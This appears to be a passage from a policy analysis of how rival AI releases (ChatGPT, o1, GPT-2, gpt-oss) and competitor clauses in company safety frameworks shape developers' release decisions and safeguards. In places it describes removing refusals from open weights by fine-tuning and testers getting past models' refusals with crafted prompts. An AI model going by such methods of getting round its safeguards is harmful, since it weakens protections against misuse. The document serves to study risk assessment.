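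Google had a clearer warning from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which compared one journalist to Hitler and tried to persuade another to divorce his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, and Google put a similar limit on Bard, Fortune reported. Google may have taken this precaution from Microsoft. If so, a rival's bad experience led it to add a safeguard, although it still launched Bard. Pichai also said that Google had given Bard one of its smaller models and would not connect a more capable one until the company could handle it well.

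When asked whether OpenAI had been reckless, Pichai said no. He thought it reasonable to release a chatbot early to give society time to adapt. He did not claim that the launch had shown chatbots to be safe.

The "already out there" argument does not appear in Gennai's reported remarks, the reported contents of the presentation or Pichai's interview with Hard Fork. It would have been a weak defence of Bard, because the harm from bad advice grows with the number of users.

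Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, now regards Google's earlier caution as a mistake. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), he said that Google had invested too little after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had been "too scared" to offer chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead a very smart insight. He was judging the business decision three years later, when the feared damage to Google's reputation had not stopped it from catching up.

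### Whether the chatbots were coming anyway

Microsoft had decided to use OpenAI's technology before ChatGPT existed. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, concluded that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft's ethicists had already warned in the spring of 2022 that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. As OpenAI's partner, Microsoft also knew much more about the models than an outside rival could.

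ChatGPT's success may have made Microsoft hurry. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. He reasoned that the first company to launch a product wins in the long run simply because it started first. His argument was about competition and would apply whether or not the product was safe.

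The evidence on Google is more mixed. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later if OpenAI had not gone first. He also said the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out, and that releasing it then would have been very risky. Several of the AI products that executives reviewed in December 2022 were already due to appear at Google's conference the following May. But Ghahramani's comments a month earlier don't sound like those of a company about to release a chatbot, and Pichai has an interest in suggesting that Google was close behind.

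Even if Pichai is right, ChatGPT affected more than Bard's release date. Google relaxed its standards for release in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and in March two reviewers still thought Bard was not ready. A few more months might have given Google time to address their objections. Google was probably already heading towards a public chatbot, and ChatGPT probably led it to release one sooner and with weaker checks.

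### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the approaches that earn rewards. The model learned to write out a long chain of thought before answering, trying different methods and correcting its own mistakes. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

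OpenAI's most useful disclosure for other developers was a pair of graphs showing that accuracy on the AIME rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, and also rose as the model used more computation to think about each question. Developers had mostly improved models by training larger ones on more text, and OpenAI had now found two more ways to improve them by spending more on computation.

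OpenAI withheld most of what a rival would need to copy the result. It did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the amounts of computation behind the graphs. It also hid the full chains of thought and showed users a summary. Its stated reasons for hiding the full chains included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the hidden reasoning for signs of manipulation.

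In the safety report published with the o1 preview, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest level at which its policy then allowed a release. It also rated the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as medium, up from low for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not enable people without expertise to create one. Rivals could therefore read that OpenAI thought its new model raised one serious risk but was still acceptable to release. That conclusion applied to a closed model with OpenAI's safeguards and did not cover a rival's model, least of all one with open weights.

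### Six followers in six months

At least six other developers released reasoning models within six months of the o1 preview.

| Developer | Model | Release | Days after o1 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
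| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

The release dates show that keeping its method secret gave OpenAI only a short lead. They don't measure how hard the step was, because the followers had different starting points and some of these releases were early previews.

### What DeepSeek took from o1

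*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credited o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's chain of thought, but said that how to do this effectively was still an open question. Researchers had tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, using other forms of reinforcement learning, and searching through many possible solutions, but none had matched o1's general reasoning. DeepSeek thus learned from OpenAI that longer reasoning could improve results, but had to work out its own method.

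Its solution was fairly simple. DeepSeek started with its existing model V3 and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. For each problem, the model produced a group of answers, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and for following the required format. Training then used the formula

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

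Here r is an answer's reward, and A determines how strongly training makes that kind of answer more or less likely. Suppose a group of four answers has one right answer, with a reward of 1, and three wrong ones, each with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. This training requires no demonstrations of how to reason. Over thousands of training steps, the model learned to write longer chains of thought and to go back and check its work.

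This first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME. When it answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for an early version of o1 under the same conditions. The finished R1 reached 79.8% in single attempts, slightly more than the December 2024 version of o1.

DeepSeek was already working in this direction before o1 appeared. Guo and colleagues cited DeepSeek's reinforcement learning research from 2023 and 2024, including the method behind the formula, published in February 2024. DeepSeek probably learned from o1 which of several lines of research was worth expanding and what score to aim for. Without o1, DeepSeek might have reached the same result later, but its paper gives no basis for estimating how much later.

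A public model can also help followers by supplying training data. In a later version of the paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. They said they had not deliberately included such data in the final stage of V3's initial training.

DeepSeek gave the next followers much more to work with than OpenAI had given it. It published its method, the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, and six smaller models trained on R1's output. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's output worked better than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. A model with only 7 billion parameters, trained the same way, solved 55.5% of the AIME problems. OpenAI released its own open reasoning models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

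### Safety testing of R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 covered the model's training, scores and limitations, as well as methods that had failed, but it had no section on safety tests. DeepSeek may have run such tests without publishing the results, but people who downloaded the weights had none to consult.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of the paper with a safety statement and a detailed supplement. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that users could get around R1's refusals to obtain plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more practical. They warned that further training by others could remove the model's protections. They rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as GPT-4o's, and as superior when combined with a separate risk control system.

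The better rating offers little reassurance about an open model, because anyone who runs R1 on their own computers can leave out the risk control system. The results also came out eight months after the weights. OpenAI had assessed o1's effect on weapons risks before releasing o1, but R1's developers cited o1 for its abilities and did not use that assessment to argue that their own model was safe.

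### The reasons on record

The table groups what is known about the main followers by the four lessons of a first move. Anthropic's entry on feasibility comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found large gains from training models to reason this way.

| Follower | Feasibility | Demand | Safety | Risk already incurred |
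|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard) | Had LaMDA already | Surprised by ChatGPT's popularity and worried about search | Own reviewers objected | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft (Bing) | Had access to OpenAI's models | Wanted to challenge Google in search | Own ethicists objected | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Cited o1 as the result to match | Not mentioned | No tests published at release | Not mentioned |
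| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Found similar gains itself | Little on record | Published its own tests | Not mentioned |

Google left no comparable account of what it took from o1 when it released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as an experiment. An empty cell in the table doesn't show that nobody at a company considered the "already out there" argument. Executives have little reason to say publicly that their product is dangerous but a rival's is too, so the argument may be more common in private than in these records.

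The two cases also differ in what had held the followers back. Google already had a chatbot and had chosen not to release it, so ChatGPT's release could test whether Google would keep holding back. The developers that followed o1 mostly needed a method that worked. No developer is known to have had a model like o1 and withheld it as too dangerous, so there was no similar decision for o1's release to reverse.

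## OpenAI's open releases of GPT-2 and gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions, openly withholding the others because they might be dangerous. It published the largest nine months later, after other groups had built copies. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. By then several Chinese companies offered open models of similar ability. OpenAI explained both decisions in detail, so outsiders can judge how much the existence of other models influenced each.

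### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts on social media. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI released the smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the schedule. The credibility scores come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers showed people text from three of the versions.

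| Release | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research organisations access to the larger versions. One of them, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and found that the model could then write consistent propaganda.

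*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract publicity.

### Copies by other groups

According to OpenAI's six-month update, by August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a version as large as the one OpenAI was withholding, but any one group could do so regardless of what the others decided, as in the unilateralist's curse.

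Two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy before November. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and said the students had never worked on language models before. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of their tests. They argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text, and that a great many people could make a similar copy. The second argument was a version of the "already out there" argument, but it relied on what others could build, since no full-size copy was public yet.

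Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2. He announced that he would publish his version, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Both he and the Brown students knew that copying the model was feasible, so feasibility alone didn't determine whether they published.

Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face kept its large conversational model private. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first released only the smaller versions of Grover, a model similar to GPT-2. The startup AI21 Labs published a model with 345 million parameters and noted that it was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21 was treating the size of models already public as a guide to what it could release, and OpenAI raised that size with each stage of GPT-2's release.

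The cost of training GPT-2 was only briefly a barrier to replicating it. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the original training cost of $43,000 with about $73 for a slightly better model, which took three hours to train. By his figures, quoted in Willison (2026), the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

### Why OpenAI published the full model

In its November announcement, OpenAI said that the small gain in credibility made it more inclined to release the largest version. That version scored 6.91, which was 0.19 points above the version published in August and 0.84 points above the one from May. The gain looked small because OpenAI measured it against its own previous release.

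OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its monitoring had found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but no sign that they were writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues listed the lack of misuse first among the reasons OpenAI had become confident enough to publish the two largest versions. They also listed useful applications of the smaller versions and lessons from research partners, but not the copies.

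In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued with its original plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote more generally that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already published. They concluded that signs of misuse should affect the timing of releases. On this reasoning, OpenAI could achieve less by withholding GPT-2 because others could build it, and the lack of misuse helped OpenAI decide when to stop withholding it. The lack of misuse seems to have mattered more in the final decision.

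But the absence of observed misuse was fairly weak evidence of safety. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe skilled criminal groups or governments well, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Most of what it could observe also involved the smaller versions. If a dangerous model had a 20% chance of causing misuse that OpenAI would notice, then by the earlier formula for quiet periods, months without such misuse would raise the probability that the model was safe from 50% to only about 56%.

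In the same announcement, OpenAI also warned that extremists could adapt the model to their ideologies. It had built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but did not consider this accurate enough for use on its own.

### What the delay achieved

OpenAI kept a model of this size from the public for at least six months, until the Brown students published theirs. The delay gave researchers time to study propaganda, detection and how easily machine-written news deceives people. Nobody has shown that the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse of the versions it had released, as one would expect if the danger was small from the start.

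Its defenders mostly valued the precedent it set. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. Clark later became more cautious about acting on forecasts, saying in 2024 that it was a big problem when people used imagined future risks to justify present policies (quoted in Willison, 2024).

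Later developers could still release models in stages, but doing so depends on keeping the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

### A worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the aim was to get AI to as many people as possible and to enable new research. In July he had said the models needed more safety tests before release, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

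Anyone with an open model's weights can train it further, so OpenAI had to consider how others might modify gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate the most harm an adversary could do with it. They assumed the adversary had skilled staff, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

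OpenAI first trained a copy of the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The copy soon refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. It kept these copies private.

OpenAI's safety framework requires strong safeguards for models with a capability rating of High. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Most safeguards stop working once a model's weights are public, so a High rating would have been hard to reconcile with an open release.

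OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tried to determine whether an adversary could train gpt-oss to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, which is a question about absolute risk. The company also asked about marginal risk, meaning whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

### Results in biology and hacking

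Wallace and colleagues compared the adapted model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For biology, they also compared it with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The expert figures in the table come from people with doctorates in relevant fields.

| Biology test | Adapted gpt-oss and o3 | Adapted gpt-oss and open models | Expert level |
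|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 1 point above o3 | About level with Kimi K2 | Above the 63% that strong experts scored, below the experts' 80% consensus |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 | Slightly above R1 | Below 54% |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Below o3 | No clear difference from any of the three | Above about 20% |
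| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | Below o3 | Clearly above all three | Below 36.4% |
| Four outside tests, on average | Similar to o3 | 3 to 5 points above R1 | Not reported |

The comparison with experts is less reassuring than the comparison with o3, because the adapted model passed a level set by experts on two of the four tests that OpenAI ran. But these were written tests, and good answers don't prove that a model could help a novice carry out the work in a laboratory.

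Further training improved the model's hacking much less. The adapted model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack unaided in any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues found that the model wasted time, misused its tools and stopped too early, and that more practice with hacking puzzles did little to fix these problems. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but repeated attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

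OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the adapted versions did not reach the High level.

### The comparison with open models

Wallace and colleagues stated in 2025 that their findings, including the comparison with existing open models, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. This is a rare case of a developer putting a form of the "already out there" argument on record. When the paper appeared at a conference in 2026, Wallace and colleagues had changed the sentence to say that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

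OpenAI wrote in its 2025 paper that releasing gpt-oss might contribute a small amount of new biological capability. In the model card, it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the abilities of open models. These statements are compatible, because a small addition need not be a significant advance.

The comparison was also only one of OpenAI's two grounds for releasing the model. The company had already concluded that gpt-oss fell below the High level. If the adapted model had reached that level while merely matching Kimi K2, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the existence of an equally dangerous open model justified releasing another. It didn't have to make that decision, so the results don't show how much weight it would give the argument if a model were clearly dangerous.

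OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little about an open model after publishing it. This reasoning is partly sound. Nobody can withdraw Kimi K2 either, so a comparison with it won't become outdated in that way. But a mistaken release is more harmful when it can't be undone, which is a reason to give more weight to absolute risk as well.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking abilities only with those of o3, a leading closed model. It had evidence that gpt-oss was less capable than o3, but it published no estimate of how much the release added to the hacking abilities of open models.

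### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked three reviewers to examine its methods: METR, which evaluates advanced AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and a new test using procedures that were not available online.

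METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and labelled six as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six and partly addressed the other. But OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an early draft of the paper, though it said its conclusions did not change.

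OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to state clearly what would count as High. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, so the remaining test, on errors in published procedures, seemed especially important. OpenAI replied that it makes such decisions through a holistic process. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

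The claim about absolute risk was harder for outsiders to check than the claim about marginal risk. They could download gpt-oss and its rivals and run public tests on all of them, but they had never seen the threshold they would need to compare the results with to judge absolute risk.

### A baseline that moved during the tests

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. SecureBio used the same version and found that the adapted gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that, given how capable these models were, gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

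The new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller without making gpt-oss any safer. If OpenAI had released it a few weeks earlier, the same abilities would have looked like a larger step, and the other two developers could have used gpt-oss as a baseline for their own releases. When several developers reach a similar level of capability at about the same time, the last to release can report the smallest increase in risk.

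The baseline also depended on companies that had apparently taken less care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, observed that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly ask what malicious users could train their open models to do when they released them. The three Chinese models refused some dangerous requests, but OpenAI's testers got past the refusals with specially written prompts. OpenAI's own safeguards were not much of an obstacle to a skilled adversary either. Besides training gpt-oss to refuse, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in the model's training. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

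Some differences in testing made gpt-oss look riskier, compared with the Chinese models, than it was. OpenAI gave gpt-oss further training and a browser, but tested the Chinese models mostly without either. An adversary could have improved those models too, so Wallace and colleagues underestimated what was already available. When a Chinese model still matched gpt-oss, that was good evidence that gpt-oss offered little extra ability.

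Other gaps could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The researchers trained it on fairly small datasets and used simple supporting software, so a determined adversary might get more out of it. They also treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although they acknowledged that convenience and reliability might matter. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. R1 and Kimi K2 need far more hardware. People who could not run those models might be able to run gpt-oss, so it was doubtful that switching costs were low, which is one of the conditions for a second release to add no misuse.

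### Whether gpt-oss became a baseline in turn

OpenAI itself used gpt-oss as a baseline. It later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content according to a written policy, and compared their safety results with those of the original gpt-oss models. It did this to check whether further training had changed the models' behaviour, not to argue that the danger already existed.

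No other developer appears to have used gpt-oss in a safety report to argue that its own release added little risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge. (The 2025 paper had put an adapted, nearly finished version one point ahead of o3.) The 2026 paper treats the narrow gap as a reason for more careful decisions before an open release.

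One likely explanation is that other open models soon overtook gpt-oss. A developer that wants to show its model adds little will compare it with the strongest open model available. The timeline of key open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four after gpt-oss, all from Chinese companies. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

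Another explanation is that few developers make such comparisons. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with existing ones. They proposed basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below them would need only simplified tests.

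Under a rule like that, developers could do less testing as closed models improved, even if their own models became more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues had warned in 2025 that successive open releases could reach the High level in small steps, so absolute risk mattered too. They expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach that level, and developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing them safely.

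## Company policies that tie safeguards to competitors

OpenAI included a rule about competitors in the safety framework it published in April 2025, four months before it released gpt-oss and compared it with Chinese open models. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also published policies under which another company's model can affect what they require of their own. Meta could take a rival's model into account when deciding whether a new model counted as dangerous. OpenAI and Google can lower the safeguards they require for a dangerous model because of a rival's model. Whether Anthropic has promised to delay such a model now depends partly on rivals' models.

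### Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped the safeguards that more capable models would need into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for instance, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe. A competitor's weak filters would not have counted as such an emergency. If AI could help prevent the catastrophe, Anthropic might relax its rules, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

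In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause. It let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk, which is a form of the "already out there" argument. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

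Anthropic wrote the 2023 exception so that it could use AI against a catastrophe. It wrote the 2024 exception so that it could relax its safeguards when keeping them would achieve little, a situation that is much more likely to arise.

### Meta and OpenAI in 2025

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that people could not already bring about with existing tools. If a rival's public model already made an attack possible, Meta could conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable that attack and give it a lower rating, before deciding on any safeguards.

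OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) borrowed part of Meta's approach but compares models with older technology. For its High rating in biology, OpenAI counts only the help a model gives novices beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A rival's release in 2026 can therefore change how OpenAI responds to a rating, but not the rating itself.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a given area if another developer has produced or released a model rated High or Critical there without comparable safeguards. It has to meet four conditions:

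- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim.

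These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024. OpenAI can't act on a forecast about a rival, and it can't lower its safeguards to the rival's level. But the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI may lower them. If a rival's filters stop 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the last condition with filters that stop 61%. Only OpenAI's own judgement that this would meaningfully increase overall risk would prevent it, and OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

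The clause also has no end date, and OpenAI does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own. A rival with a closed model could install better filters a week after OpenAI lowered its safeguards. OpenAI would then have weaker safeguards than the rival whose lax safeguards had justified the change.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary safety reviews. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses by reviewing other companies' dangerous models and public evidence about their safeguards. The four conditions don't apply to this step, so a reviewer who thinks the baseline risk is already high could accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI announcing a change. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

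### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The third version of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic describes the previous version as a commitment to bring its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others did, although the 2024 clause had already weakened that commitment.

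One of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the change was that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the ambiguous results made its case weak.

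The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and increasingly favoured competitiveness and growth. The third was that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its highest safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

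The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations is widest for AI that can automate research. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system would not make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, record all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and get outside review of its reports. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

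For known chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. It introduced ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. In this area the new policy, as written, is stricter than the 2024 clause, which would have let Anthropic weaken these safeguards in response to a careless rival.

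### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors. The table is based on the version of 8 July 2026. The commitments in the first two rows concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of progress.

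| Situation | Evidence needed | Commitment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
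| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are careful. If one close competitor is careless, the promise doesn't apply, even if all the others take every precaution.

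Careful competitors also have to be able to prove that they are careful. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and for each one that is careful, Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence of this. If all four are careful, Anthropic has a 41% chance (0.8^4) of getting strong evidence about all of them. If each also has an independent 10% chance of being careless, the chance that all four are careful and Anthropic has strong evidence of it falls to 27%. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have too little information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

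If OpenAI can't find out how good a rival's safeguards are, it must keep its own, because it can't confirm that the rival's are weak. But the same lack of information leaves Anthropic with no duty to delay, because it has no evidence that all its competitors are careful.

Anthropic hopes such commitments will help avoid an accidental race to weaker safety standards. They could do so if other companies publish convincing evidence of their own precautions. But if every developer made the same promise and each waited for evidence about the rest, none would have to delay. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who chose safe development encouraged their opponents to do the same, but one player had to choose it first.

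Anthropic can still move first. An April 2026 revision to its policy clarified that it may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly consider doing so, but the policy doesn't require it to.

### How Anthropic must justify relying on marginal risk

Anthropic has also written rules for decisions that rely on marginal risk. It publishes Risk Reports on its models every three to six months. Further requirements apply if it concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. The report must then cover how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

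Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors, must also approve the report.

This makes it harder for managers to use a rival as a casual excuse. An explicit admission that the total risk is high would also help regulators. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether marginal risk played a major role. It may also redact the public version of a report, although at least 200 employees must receive the full text. If the report covers highly capable models and the redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must arrange a full outside review.

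### Google's comparison with public models

Google's September 2025 policy already took rivals' models into account. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026. Like OpenAI, Google uses an older baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. Google asks whether the model could add to the expected harm from misuse compared with a world without generative AI.

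When Google decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, its reviewers may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Other considerations include how well Google's own safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

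Google doesn't list rivals' models as a consideration when it assesses the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions or speed up AI research. This makes sense for those risks, because a second model that can escape control adds a danger of its own.

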